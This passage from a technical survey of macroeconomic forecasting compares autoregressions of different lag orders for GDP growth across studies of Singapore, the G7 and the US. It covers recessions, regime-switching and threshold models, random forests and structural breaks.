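Attolico's data cover the 134 quarters from 1990Q1 to 2023Q2. Attolico fitted the models to the first 108 and made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for the remaining 26, which start in 2017Q1. The target was quarter-on-quarter growth, not annualised.

The AR(3) had the lowest RMSFE over the 26 quarters. According to the footnote, other orders may do marginally better before, during or after the pandemic, or when it is excluded, but the footnote does not identify those orders or give the margins. The AR(3) could have had the lowest RMSFE overall without having the lowest in any of these periods, if a different order was best in each one and did badly in the rest.

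The thesis then uses the AR(3), a dynamic factor model and a random walk as benchmarks for nine richer models. Its methods chapter defines the random walk as a forecast that growth will equal its latest value (the no-change forecast). Attolico reported the richer models' errors and their ratios to the benchmarks, but not the benchmarks' RMSFEs. The first three rows below give benchmark RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly growth, calculated by dividing the richer models' errors by those ratios.

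| Model | All 26 quarters | 2017–2019 (12) | 2020 (4) | 2021 to mid-2023 (10) | Excluding 2020 (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 5.22 | 2.93 | 11.43 | 2.90 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic factor model | 4.02 | 1.24 | 9.11 | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| AR(3) | 3.51 | 1.88 | 7.73 | 1.96 | 1.92 |
| Random forest | 2.65 | 0.98 | 5.83 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| Principal component regression | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.53 |
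| Elastic net | 1.29 | 0.77 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 1.15 |

(The elastic net row uses the square roots of the published mean squared errors, because the printed RMSFEs do not match them.)

Over all 26 quarters, the nine richer models had RMSFEs 20 to 63% below the AR(3)'s and 46 to 75% below the no-change forecast's. Without 2020, the reductions were 20 to 48% relative to the AR(3) and 47 to 66% relative to the no-change forecast. The AR(3) was more accurate than a richer model in only one comparison, by 4% against principal component regression after 2020.

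Most of that advantage probably comes from extra information that no choice of lags could replace. The richer models appear to have received each indicator's value for the quarter being forecast. Some of the most influential indicators were employee compensation, gross operating surplus (roughly, profits) and taxes less subsidies, which add up to GDP when it is measured by income. A forecaster would not normally have these figures before the GDP figure itself.

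The AR(3)'s lower error than the no-change forecast is also weak evidence for three lags. Its relative RMSFE was 0.67 overall and between 0.64 and 0.68 in every period. If growth in successive quarters were uncorrelated, forecasting average growth would give a ratio of 0.71. With a correlation of −0.17, as in the earlier example of a seasonal series, the same forecast would give 0.65. Attolico did not include a constant-growth benchmark, so it is unclear whether the AR(3) would have beaten one.

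### How fragile the AR(3) result is

The four quarters of 2020 account for 75% of the AR(3)'s total squared error, so the ranking of the orders depends largely on them. If the AR(3) missed one of those quarters by 12 points, another order that missed it by 11.7 points and did equally well in the other 25 quarters would have an overall RMSFE about 1% lower. In theory, adding a second lag lowers the RMSFE by about the same amount in US data.

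Rankings also changed between the calmer periods. The dynamic factor model's RMSFE was 34% below the AR(3)'s from 2017 to 2019, but the AR(3)'s was 27% below the dynamic factor model's from 2021 onwards. Since a lead that large reversed within a few years, the "marginal" differences between autoregressions can reverse too.

Leaving out 2020 doesn't solve the problem, because only 22 forecasts remain, in groups of 12 and 10. By the earlier calculation, even with 26 forecasts the best-scoring of four equally accurate orders could easily look 4% better than it really is. Attolico tested whether the richer models differed significantly from the AR(3), but reported no test of the orders against each other.

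The order was also chosen using the same quarters on which the forecasts were scored. This look-ahead favours the AR(3), so it does not weaken the claim that the richer models forecast better, but it does weaken any claim that three lags will be best for Singapore in future.

Attolico also defends the AR(3) as a compromise that captures more than an AR(1) with fewer coefficients than longer models. With 108 or more quarters of data, though, the extra coefficient for a fourth lag raises the expected RMSFE by only about 0.5%.

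### Seasonality and the third lag

The target is not seasonally adjusted. Unlike the richer models, the AR(3) has no indicator variables for the quarters, only a constant and three lags, so the lag coefficients have to capture any seasonal pattern.

Three lags can reproduce a fixed seasonal pattern exactly. Let $s_t$ be the seasonal part of growth, measured from the yearly average. Four successive values sum to zero, so

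$$
s_t=-(s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}+s_{t-3}).
$$

An AR(3) with a weight of −1 on each lag would reproduce this pattern exactly, as would an AR(4) with a weight of 1 on the fourth lag, since $s_t=s_{t-4}$. In real data the lags also contain noise, so the best weights are closer to zero.

In the earlier example, growth is low in every first quarter, the seasonal pattern makes up half the variance, and the rest is noise. The table gives the lowest RMSFE for each order, with the standard deviation of growth set to 1. It also shows how a 10-point shortfall in one quarter's growth would change later forecasts through its own lag.

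| | AR(1) | AR(2) | AR(3) | AR(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSFE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Change in the forecast one quarter later, points | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Change in the forecast four quarters later, points | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.3 |

In normal times, seasonality alone makes each extra lag look useful, and the AR(4) should forecast best. A collapse followed by a rebound favours the AR(3), because its negative weights, which only capture seasonality, lead it to predict the largest rebound in the next quarter. The AR(4) predicts a smaller rebound and then another slump a year later.

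The collapse of Singapore's GDP in the second quarter of 2020 and its rebound in the third may explain why three lags beat four overall, but the coefficients also reflect the business cycle and, after 2020, the pandemic itself. A simple check would be to give all four autoregressions the same quarterly indicators as the richer models and score them again. If the AR(3) then lost its lead, its third lag was mostly a substitute for seasonal adjustment.

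### The G7: usually one lag, never more than three

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, give more evidence on which orders the data support, although they did not set out to compare them. They built prediction intervals for annual GDP growth and inflation around the IMF's published forecasts and compared them with intervals from several time-series models for 2013 to 2023. Their main univariate benchmark was an AR(1) fitted to quarterly data. As a check, they also used BIC to reselect the order as data accumulated, allowing up to eight lags.

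For GDP growth in seven economies, BIC selected one lag most often and never more than three. For inflation, it usually selected three to five lags and at least once selected six, so it could select longer models when the data supported them. The contrast with unadjusted data probably arises because the OECD's quarterly growth rates are normally seasonally adjusted, which removes the main reason for a fourth lag to matter.

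This result does not mean that one lag forecasts best, because BIC can leave out a lag that would improve forecasts. With 100 quarters of data, it would drop a second lag with a t-statistic of 1.8, even though keeping that lag would probably reduce the forecast error slightly.

Becker and colleagues also scored both versions of the autoregression. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far an entire forecast distribution lies from the outcome. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. These are the scores for forecasts of the current year:

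| Target and forecast date | AR(1) | Order chosen by BIC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, spring | 0.816 | 0.739 | −9% |
| GDP growth, autumn | 0.337 | 0.333 | −1% |
| Inflation, spring | 0.454 | 0.464 | +2% |
| Inflation, autumn | 0.195 | 0.183 | −6% |

The 9% gain for GDP growth in spring is surprisingly large, given that BIC usually picks the same model as the benchmark. The gain must come mostly from the minority of cases in which BIC chose another order. The test years include 2020, so a few pandemic forecasts may explain much of the gain. Becker and colleagues concluded that the alternatives to their main benchmarks mostly improved forecasts only slightly and inconsistently.

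These scores don't show which order is best for one-quarter forecasts either. A spring forecast of annual growth combines the first quarter's figure with forecasts for the next three, so it tests the autoregression over several horizons. The version with a selected order also switches between models, so its score doesn't measure the accuracy of two lags or three lags alone.

### The United States: one lag or two

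For US growth, the BIC values in *Lag Length Selection Using Information Criteria* put the AR(2) ahead of the AR(1) by only 0.0011. It is easier to see how little that is after converting the values into weights. If all four orders were equally plausible beforehand, the approximate probability of each after seeing the data is proportional to

$$
\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{T}{2}\,\big[\text{BIC}(p)-\text{BIC}_{\min}\big]\right).
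$$

The same formula with AIC gives weights that reflect expected forecasting performance instead of the probability of being the true model. With $T$ at about 200 quarters, the results are:

| Order | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) | Weight from BIC | Weight from AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 46% | 11% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7% |

BIC gives nearly equal weight to the models with one and two lags, and makes three or four lags very unlikely. AIC favours two lags more clearly but still gives nearly a quarter of the weight to the models with three and four. The samples differ slightly by order, and this alone could reverse the BIC ranking of the one-lag and two-lag models.

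Adding the term spread doesn't make the choice clearer. In the same chapter's models with equal numbers of lags of growth and of the spread, BIC is 2.3408 with two lags of each and 2.3411 with one, an even smaller gap.

All these figures come from fitted equations, not from forecasts of new quarters. Marcellino's comparison for 1990 to 2001 does use forecasts, and in it the AR(4) beat the AR(1) by 5% one quarter ahead. But it leaves out the AR(2) and AR(3), so the second lag might have provided much of the gain. It also covers only 12 years, too few to distinguish a true gain of 5% from luck with any confidence.

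### Which orders researchers use

Published benchmarks include models of all four orders. The table lists the main examples, with the reason for choosing the order where the study gives a clear one.

| Order | Study | Series | Role or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Becker and colleagues | Quarterly growth, G7 | Main univariate benchmark; such models are common, and simple ones have forecast US growth well |
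| 1 | Chang and Hanson | US GDP | Benchmark for Federal Reserve staff forecasts |
| 1 | Ang, Piazzesi and Wei | US growth | Benchmark for forecasts based on interest rates |
| 2 | *Lag Length Selection Using Information Criteria* | US growth | Lowest BIC |
| 3 | Attolico | Singapore's growth, unadjusted | Lowest RMSFE over the full test period |
| 4 | Marcellino | Log of US GDP | Benchmark for linear and non-linear models |
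| 4 | Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana | Madagascar's year-on-year growth | Benchmark for machine-learning models |
| Chosen by BIC | Stock and Watson | US growth | Benchmark for asset prices and other predictors |
| Chosen by BIC, up to 8 | Becker and colleagues | Quarterly growth, G7 | Check on the AR(1) |
| Chosen by residual variance, up to 8 | Cooper | Level of US GNP | Includes older naive rules as special cases |

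The orders in the first column are not all directly comparable. Marcellino's lags are of log GDP, those for Madagascar are of overlapping annual growth rates, and those for Singapore may be capturing seasonality in place of seasonal indicators. Studies that use ordinary quarterly growth usually use one lag, two lags or the order selected by BIC.

Most of these researchers wanted a benchmark for another method and had little reason to search for the best autoregression, so the popularity of one lag is not evidence that it forecasts best.

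## Forecast accuracy and dynamics in expansions and recessions

A full-sample RMSFE combines calm and volatile quarters, so it can't show which periods account for a model's ranking. Several researchers have therefore computed separate RMSFEs for expansions and recessions. They did this mainly to compare autoregressions with richer models, so drawing conclusions about lag order from their results takes some care.

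### An AR(2) in good times and bad

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared forecasts of quarterly US growth from 1992 to 2010, using only data available when each forecast was made. Their benchmark was an AR(2). The rivals included:

- two non-linear autoregressions, one that responds to the depth of the current recession and one that switches between regimes;
- several vector autoregressions and a DSGE model;
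- an autoregression with an extra predictor from a regime-switching dynamic factor model;
- the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

Every method had larger errors in recessions. In expansions, the other methods were at best about as accurate as the AR(2). In recessions, the vector autoregressions were less accurate than the AR(2), and the DSGE model was only slightly more accurate. Only the factor model and the Blue Chip survey beat the AR(2) by a statistically significant margin. The factor model's RMSFE was about 42% below the AR(2)'s one and two quarters ahead. Chauvet and Potter concluded that forecasters could gain a lot by using one model for normal times and another for abrupt changes.

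The AR(2) was therefore a strong benchmark in expansions and a weak one in recessions. But only 11 of the 76 quarters fell in recessions, those of 2001 and 2007–2009. The factor model also used four monthly indicators that the NBER committee uses to date recessions, so some of its advantage came from more recent data.

### How a few quarters decide the verdict

Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, extended the exercise to the 107 quarters from 1985Q1 to 2011Q3, 14 of them in recession. The study allows a comparison of lag orders because it scores two autoregressions, an AR(2) and the constant-growth forecast, or AR(0). The table gives their RMSFEs in percentage points for forecasts made at two dates.

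| Forecast date | Quarters scored | AR(0) | AR(2) | Reduction from the two lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the quarter | Expansion (93) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0% |
| | Recession (14) | 4.56 | 4.34 | 5% |
| | All (107) | 2.30 | 2.24 | 3% |
| First week after the quarter | Expansion (93) | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1% |
| | Recession (14) | 4.50 | 3.73 | 17% |
| | All (107) | 2.28 | 2.07 | 9% |

In expansions, past growth was almost useless for forecasting, and predicting average growth was just as accurate. In recessions, the two lags of growth improved the forecasts, but much more at the later forecast date, because forecasts made in the first week of a quarter must use lags that are one quarter older.

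The full-sample figure of 9% describes neither regime. Siliverstovs recommends looking instead at the running sum of squared-error differences, a measure that Welch and Goyal (2008) introduced:

$$
C_t=\sum_{s\le t}\left(e_{0,s}^2-e_{2,s}^2\right),
$$

where $e_0$ and $e_2$ are the errors of the AR(0) and the AR(2). The sum rises in every quarter in which the AR(2) is more accurate. A steady climb means a small but regular advantage, a flat line means no advantage, and a jump means that one quarter made the difference. For these two models the line was mostly flat between recessions and jumped during them.

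The table's figures show how lopsided this was. For forecasts made after the quarter ended, the AR(2)'s total gain was

$$
\underbrace{93\,(1.712^2-1.691^2)}_{\text{expansions: }6.6}+\underbrace{14\,(4.499^2-3.726^2)}_{\text{recessions: }89.0}=95.7 .
$$

So 13% of the quarters accounted for 93% of the gain. If the sample had contained no recession, a researcher would have found no reason to prefer two lags to none.

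Large differences between expansions and recessions can also cancel out in a full-sample score. Siliverstovs tested models that added one monthly indicator to a single lag of growth. With housing starts as the indicator, the RMSFE of forecasts made after the end of the quarter was 1% higher than the AR(2)'s over the whole sample, but 18% higher in expansions and 29% lower in recessions. The best of these models, which used an index of new manufacturing orders, beat the AR(2) by 6% in expansions and 36% in recessions.

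### Two hundred series, GDP components and Singapore

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability*, checked whether the pattern holds beyond GDP. They forecast 216 quarterly US series from 1985 to mid-2018 with an AR(4) alone and with the same AR(4) plus five common factors from a large data set. The table gives the share of series for which the factor model had the lower RMSFE.

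| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 quarters | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 quarters | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

Over all quarters, the AR(4) and the factor model appear about evenly matched. The AR(4) was more accurate for most series in expansions, while the factor model was more accurate for most series in recessions. For 78% of the series, the model that forecast better one quarter ahead in recessions was also better overall, even though recessions made up only about a tenth of the period.

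For GDP itself, the factor model's one-quarter RMSFE was 17% above the AR(4)'s in expansions, 23% below it in recessions and 2% above it overall. Recession quarters must therefore have contributed about 42% of the AR(4)'s total squared error.

All 216 series went through the same three recessions, so this evidence is weaker than the number of series makes it look. Siliverstovs and Wochner partly addressed this by starting the forecasts in 1980, which added two recessions. The factor model was then more accurate for 71% of series in recessions and 46% in expansions. With rolling windows, the gap narrowed to 56% versus 45%.

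In *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, Garciga and Knotek (2017) tried to beat an AR(2) by forecasting GDP growth from the past growth of its components, such as consumer spending, or of GDP without inventories and trade. They tested this with real-time data over 100 quarters from 1992 to 2016, 11 of them in recession.

In recessions, the best forecast one quarter ahead was also the simplest, which assumed that GDP would grow as fast as consumer spending did in the latest published quarter. For forecasts made at the start of a quarter, its RMSFE was 42% below the AR(2)'s, nearly matching the elaborate factor model of Chauvet and Potter. Two quarters ahead, it was 24% lower. The same rule was a poor choice for routine use, because its RMSFE over all 100 quarters was 7% above the AR(2)'s in a parallel exercise with mid-quarter forecasts. In expansions, an autoregression in consumer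 spending had an RMSFE 4 to 6% below that of the AR(2) in GDP.

The two best-performing rules differ mainly in persistence, or how much weight they give to the latest quarter, rather than in the number of lags. The recession rule gives that quarter full weight, so its forecasts of spending growth do not return to the average, while the expansion rule's forecasts gradually do.

Results for Singapore were similar. Chow, Fei and Han (2023), in *Forecasting GDP with Many Predictors in a Small Open Economy*, compared a quarterly autoregression's forecasts for late 2007 to 2020 with those from two methods that use many monthly indicators. One method averaged the forecasts from single-indicator models, and the other condensed the indicators into factors before forecasting. The methods performed about equally well in stable periods, but the factor method tended to beat both the autoregression and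 the averaged forecasts during the global financial crisis.

### Does a different order win in recessions?

In all these studies, richer models improve most on autoregressions during recessions. This does not imply that forecasters should switch from an AR(1) to an AR(3), or the reverse, when a recession begins. An autoregression of any order uses only past GDP, so a model with current data on business orders or employment can beat all four autoregressions in a recession even if their ranking stays the same.

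The few comparisons of orders are indirect. Siliverstovs and Wochner repeated their test of one-quarter-ahead forecasts with an AR(1) and with the average of past values as the benchmark. If extra lags matter more in recessions, moving from one lag to four should make the benchmark harder to beat mainly in recession quarters.

| Benchmark | Series on which the factor model won: expansions | Recessions | Median relative RMSFE: expansions | Recessions |
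|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | 73% | 74% | 0.943 | 0.851 |
| AR(1) | 47% | 63% | 1.002 | 0.935 |
| AR(4) | 39% | 62% | 1.009 | 0.953 |

When the autoregressive benchmark went from one lag to four, the share of series on which the factor model beat it fell by 8 percentage points in expansions but only 1 point in recessions, which suggests that the extra lags helped more in expansions. The median ratio suggests the opposite, since it rose by about 2% in recessions and less than 1% in expansions. GDP is only one of the 216 series behind these results.

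Garciga and Knotek tried all four orders, though for components of GDP. They fitted autoregressions to consumer spending and used the results as mid-quarter forecasts of GDP growth. With one to four lags, the RMSFEs relative to the AR(2) in GDP were 1.00, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. For GDP without inventories and trade, all four ratios were between 0.93 and 0.94, so extra lags can help with one series but not with a closely related one. These figures cover all quarters together.

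Scoring by regime also wrongly rewards forecasts that were too gloomy, because quarters are classed as recessions when growth turns out low. If growth in the 14 recession quarters was on average 4 points below the AR(0) forecasts in the first table, lowering every forecast by one point would cut the mean squared error in recessions by $2\times4-1=7$. The recession RMSFE would fall from 4.5 to 3.6, slightly better than the AR(2)'s. But if the original forecasts were right on average over the whole sample, the RMSFE would rise from 1.7 to 2.3 in expansions and from 2.3 to 2.5 overall. Marcellino's zero-growth forecast is an extreme case, since it was the best of 55 in recessions but very poor at other times.

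A gain in forecast accuracy during recessions is convincing only if larger errors in expansions do not offset it. The AR(2) meets this condition against the AR(0), and so does the model with new orders. The model with housing starts does not, and neither does the factor model's one-quarter forecast of GDP.

### Hamilton's switching mean

To ask whether the best order depends on the regime, it helps to have a model in which the behaviour of growth depends on it. James Hamilton proposed the best-known one in a 1989 article in the journal *Econometrica*. It is an AR(4) around an average that jumps between two values:

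$$
g_t-\mu_{s_t}=\phi_1\,(g_{t-1}-\mu_{s_{t-1}})+\dots+\phi_4\,(g_{t-4}-\mu_{s_{t-4}})+u_t .
$$

The regime $s_t$ is either expansion or recession. It follows a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current regime. Because the regime is unobserved, the model estimates the probability of each one from GDP growth.

Hamilton fitted a four-lag autoregression, with average growth that switches between two regimes, to US GNP from the early 1950s to 1984. Quarterly growth averaged about 1.16% in expansions and −0.36% in recessions. An expansion had a 90% chance of lasting another quarter and a recession a 75% chance, so the average lengths were about ten quarters and four. Once the average could switch, growth in the latest two quarters explained almost nothing more, with lag coefficients of 0.01 and −0.06. The third and fourth coefficients were about −0.25 and −0.21.

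That result raises the possibility that lags in an ordinary autoregression partly stand in for the regime. A simplified version of the model makes this easy to check. Keep Hamilton's averages and rounded probabilities, drop all four lags, and let the rest of growth be pure noise with a variance of 0.59. Within each regime the best order is then zero. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$
\rho_k=\frac{V_\mu}{V_\mu+0.59}\,(0.90+0.75-1)^k=0.44\times0.65^k ,
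$$

where $V_\mu=0.47$ is the variance that comes from switching between the two averages. This gives 0.29, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08 at lags one to four, not far from the 0.33, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.11 in US data. The partial autocorrelations at lags two and three are 0.11 and 0.05. With 100 quarters of data, where a lag needs about 0.10 to be worth estimating, a researcher would pick an AR(2). Both lags would earn their place only because weak growth in the last two quarters is a sign that the economy is in recession.

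The next table shows the forecast errors of fixed linear models with known coefficients in this artificial economy, grouped by the regime of the quarter being forecast. The figures are RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly growth.

| Forecast | Expansions | Recessions | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(0) | 0.882 | 1.330 | 1.030 |
| AR(1) | 0.884 | 1.205 | 0.986 |
| AR(2) | 0.882 | 1.190 | 0.980 |

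The AR(2) is no better than a forecast of average growth in expansions, but 11% better in recessions. Siliverstovs found nearly the same pattern in real data. Here the pattern comes from a single AR(2) with constant coefficients, so such a pattern is not evidence that forecasters should use a different order in each regime. Adding a second lag to the AR(1) lowers its error by 0.2% in expansions and 1.3% in recessions, and the AR(2) has the smallest error of the autoregressions with lags in both regimes.

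### Threshold and state-dependent autoregressions

Hamilton's model uses the same four lag coefficients in both regimes. A threshold autoregression lets everything differ, including the order:

$$
g_t=
\begin{cases}
a_0+a_1g_{t-1}+\dots+a_{p}\,g_{t-p}+u_t & \text{if } g_{t-d}\ge c,\\
b_0+b_1g_{t-1}+\dots+b_{q}\,g_{t-q}+u_t & \text{if } g_{t-d}< c .
\end{cases}
$$

The regime depends on whether growth $d$ quarters ago was above the threshold $c$, so the forecaster always knows which equation applies. The orders $p$ and $q$ can be chosen by minimising a joint AIC,

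$$
T_1\ln\hat\sigma_1^2+T_2\ln\hat\sigma_2^2+2(p+1)+2(q+1),
$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of quarters in the two regimes.

Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, gives a numerical example with two lags in each regime, designed to resemble measures of economic activity:

$$
g_t=
\begin{cases}
2+0.8\,g_{t-1}-0.2\,g_{t-2}+u_t & \text{if } g_{t-1}\ge 0,\\
0.25+1.1\,g_{t-1}-0.4\,g_{t-2}+u_t & \text{if } g_{t-1}<0 .
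\end{cases}
$$

Suppose growth was 1% two quarters ago and −2% in the latest quarter. The lower equation applies and forecasts $0.25-2.2-0.4=-2.35\%$. The upper equation would have forecast $2-1.6-0.2=0.2\%$. The difference in constants accounts for 1.75 points of the 2.55-point gap, and the different weights on the two lags account for the other 0.8.

This freedom makes the model easy to overfit. Orders from one to four in each regime give 16 combinations. Trying four values of $d$ and 20 thresholds raises the number of candidates to 1,280, and some will fit well by luck. The lower regime also has few observations. As calculated earlier, 20 quarters justify an extra lag only if its partial autocorrelation exceeds 0.22, so the data will rarely support a long autoregression for recessions.

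Other models replace the sudden switch with a gradual one, as in the smooth-transition autoregressions that Marcellino tested. More generally, a state-dependent autoregression lets each coefficient vary with the condition of the economy:

$$
g_t=\mu(S_t)+\phi_1(S_t)\,g_{t-1}+\phi_2(S_t)\,g_{t-2}+u_t ,
$$

where $S_t$ can hold past growth, the date or any other observed variables. The effective order then changes by itself. If $\phi_2$ is zero in expansions and positive in recessions, the model is an AR(1) in one and an AR(2) in the other.

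### Do these models forecast better?

Clements and Krolzig (1998) tested both leading types of non-linear model in *A Comparison of the Forecast Performance of Markov-Switching and Threshold Autoregressive Models of US GNP*. The non-linear models captured features of the business cycle that a linear autoregression misses, but they had no clear advantage in forecasting. In simulations, the linear autoregression still forecast well even when a non-linear model generated the data.

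Goulet Coulombe's simulations were more favorable to threshold models. With data from the two-equation example above, the threshold model was much more accurate than a linear AR(2) at short horizons, though the linear model was competitive at longer ones. When a linear AR(2) generated the data, the linear model was best at every horizon. The results probably differ from Clements and Krolzig's because the example's two equations are so different that using one set of coefficients for both regimes reduces forecast accuracy.

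Results on real data were less encouraging. Goulet Coulombe forecast five US series, including GDP, from 2003 to 2014 and compared each method with an AR(4). For unemployment, the smooth-transition model performed similarly to the AR(4) or worse. A more flexible state-dependent autoregression outperformed the threshold and smooth-transition models on average across the series and horizons.

That flexible model is a "macroeconomic random forest". It uses decision trees, each of which splits past quarters into groups by observed variables, such as whether employment was growing, and fits a small regression within each group. A single tree overfits badly, so the method grows many, each on a random part of the data and with a random choice of variables at every split. Averaging the trees gives a value for each coefficient in each quarter.

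When Goulet Coulombe let the coefficients of an AR(2) vary in this way, little autoregression remained. In the equation for quarterly GDP growth, the sum of the two lag coefficients was below its ordinary least-squares value most of the time, and its 68% uncertainty band often included zero. The equation depended mostly on the intercept, which moved among roughly three levels: one for recessions, about 3.5% for expansions before 1985, and slightly below 3% for later expansions. At many horizons, a forest with no separate autoregressive terms predicted GDP about as well.

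This agrees with Hamilton's small coefficients on the first two lags and with the artificial economy above. Past growth can still be useful, because the forest could use up to eight lags of GDP growth to set the intercept. It seems to matter mostly as a clue to the current average, and much less as a source of momentum within a regime. If so, deciding how far to lower the average would help a forecaster in a recession more than choosing the number of lags.

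The version of the forest with the most accurate GDP forecasts supports this reading. It added two factors drawn from many economic and financial series, and its RMSFE was just under 20% lower than the AR(4)'s. It predicted the 2008 fall in GDP one quarter ahead. But the test covered 48 quarters with only one recession, so the forest's success depends heavily on that episode.

### Recognising the regime in time

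Even if each regime had its own best order, a forecaster would have to know the regime to choose the right one. The table shows the value of that knowledge in the artificial economy with two averages, assuming that the forecaster knows the regime of some quarter with certainty and uses no other information.

| Latest quarter whose regime is known | RMSFE relative to an AR(2) |
|---|---|
| The quarter being forecast | 0.78 |
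| One quarter earlier | 0.95 |
| Two quarters earlier | 1.01 |
| Three quarters earlier | 1.03 |

Knowing next quarter's regime would cut the error by 22%, but knowing the current one cuts it by only 5%, because the economy may switch before the next quarter. If the forecaster knows only the previous quarter's regime, a plain AR(2) is more accurate. The NBER committee's announcements usually come far too late to help. Separate RMSFEs for recessions overstate what a forecaster could gain by switching models, since the researcher sorts the errors with dates that nobody had at the time.

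A Markov-switching model avoids the wait by working out the probability of recession from GDP itself, but it needs more than one bad quarter to be convinced. Suppose the economy was certainly in expansion last quarter, and growth then comes in at −0.36%, the recession average. The prior chance of recession was 10%, and such a figure is about seven times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. By Bayes' rule,

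$$
P(\text{recession})=\frac{0.10\times7.1}{0.10\times7.1+0.90}=0.44 .
$$

The probability rises to 82% after a second quarter like this one. By then the recession is two quarters old, the GDP figures have arrived with a delay, and recessions in this economy last only four quarters on average.

Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, saw this happen in real-time forecasts of the 2007–2009 recession. Their Markov-switching model's forecasts fell sharply only in 2009Q1, one quarter before the recession ended. They proposed a method that looks for warnings in financial markets instead. It begins with the probability of a recession $h$ quarters ahead, estimated from the term spread:

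$$
\hat P_{t,h}=\Phi(\hat\gamma_0+\hat\gamma_1\,\text{spread}_t),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The forecaster then adds this probability to a one-lag regression for growth $h$ quarters ahead:

$$
\hat g_{t+h}=\hat\rho_0+\hat\rho_1\,g_t+\hat\delta\,\hat P_{t,h}.
$$

With a negative $\hat\delta$, a higher probability of recession lowers the forecast. The regime shifts the intercept but doesn't change the weight on past growth or the order of the model. Interest rates are available immediately and are not revised. To avoid using recession dates before they were announced, Kotchoni and Stevanovic ended each estimation sample at the latest turning point the NBER had announced.

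They tested the model in real time on forecasts from 1981Q4 to 2015Q4, a period with 16 quarters of recession. The table gives the model's RMSFE relative to each rival's for forecasts four quarters ahead, scored against revised GDP. The values are square roots of the published ratios.

| Rival | All quarters | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AR(1) plus the term spread itself | 0.94 | 0.99 |
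| Markov-switching intercept, one lag | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Markov-switching intercept and lag coefficient | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Adding the recession probability to an AR(1) lowered the error by 7% overall and 15% in recessions, but only the overall gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. In recessions, adding the spread itself worked almost as well, so most of the gain there came from the information in interest rates.

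A year ahead, both Markov-switching models had RMSFEs about 13% higher than the plain AR(1) over all quarters, and 1 to 2% higher even in recessions, calculated by dividing their rows of the table by the AR(1) row. One of them let the lag coefficient change with the regime, but this did not help.

In recessions, however, the Markov-switching models beat the new method at shorter horizons, except at three and four quarters ahead, where the term spread best predicts recessions. Over the full period, using the recession probability improved on the AR(1) only for forecasts of revised GDP three to seven quarters ahead. When the target was first-release GDP, the plain AR(1) was more accurate at every horizon.

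Garciga and Knotek suggest a similar use for a real-time recession indicator. A forecaster could use an AR(2) in consumer spending during expansions and switch to its latest growth rate in recessions. Applied to lag order, the same idea would weight two autoregressions by the probability of each regime:

$$
\hat g_{t+1}=\hat P\,\hat g^{\text{recession}}_{t+1}+(1-\hat P)\,\hat g^{\text{expansion}}_{t+1}.
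$$

If a two-lag recession equation and a one-lag expansion equation gave forecasts half a point apart, a 40% probability of recession would move the combined forecast only 0.2 points from the expansion equation's. Uncertainty about the regime thus reduces an already small adjustment.

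## Lasting breaks in growth and volatility

A structural break is a lasting change in the average, persistence or volatility of growth, unlike a recession, which ends within a few quarters. A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much of the older data to keep, and that choice affects how many lags are worth estimating.

### A shift in average growth

Suppose average growth moves permanently from $\mu$ to $\mu+d$, and growth has the same autocorrelations around the new average as around the old one. A forecaster who has not noticed continues to use the old equation:

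$$
\hat g_{t+1}=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\beta_i\,(g_{t+1-i}-\mu).
$$

Once $k$ quarters have followed the shift, the latest $k$ values of growth are higher by $d$ on average. They raise the forecast by $d$ times the sum of their coefficients, but growth itself has risen by the full $d$. The average forecast error is therefore

$$
d\,\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,p)}\beta_i\Big).
$$

The table gives this error for a one-point shift. The AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.34, and the AR(2) has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2.

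| Quarters since the shift | Constant-growth | AR(1) | AR(2) | No-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0 |

The AR(2) adapts further than the AR(1) because its coefficients have a larger sum, not because it has more of them. An AR(4) whose coefficients sum to 0.34 would end with the same error as the AR(1), but would take four quarters to reach it.

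The no-change forecast adapts fully after one quarter, but it also carries all of that quarter's noise into the next forecast. Suppose growth really follows this AR(2) around its average, and measure $d$ in standard deviations of growth. Two or more quarters after the shift, the mean squared errors are

$$
\text{AR(1): }0.86+0.44\,d^2,\qquad
\text{AR(2): }0.83+0.25\,d^2,\qquad
\text{no-change: }1.25 .
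$$

A no-change forecast beats the AR(1) only if the shift in growth exceeds 0.95 standard deviations, and beats the AR(2) only if it exceeds 1.30. US annualised growth has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, so these thresholds are about 3.2 and 4.4 points.

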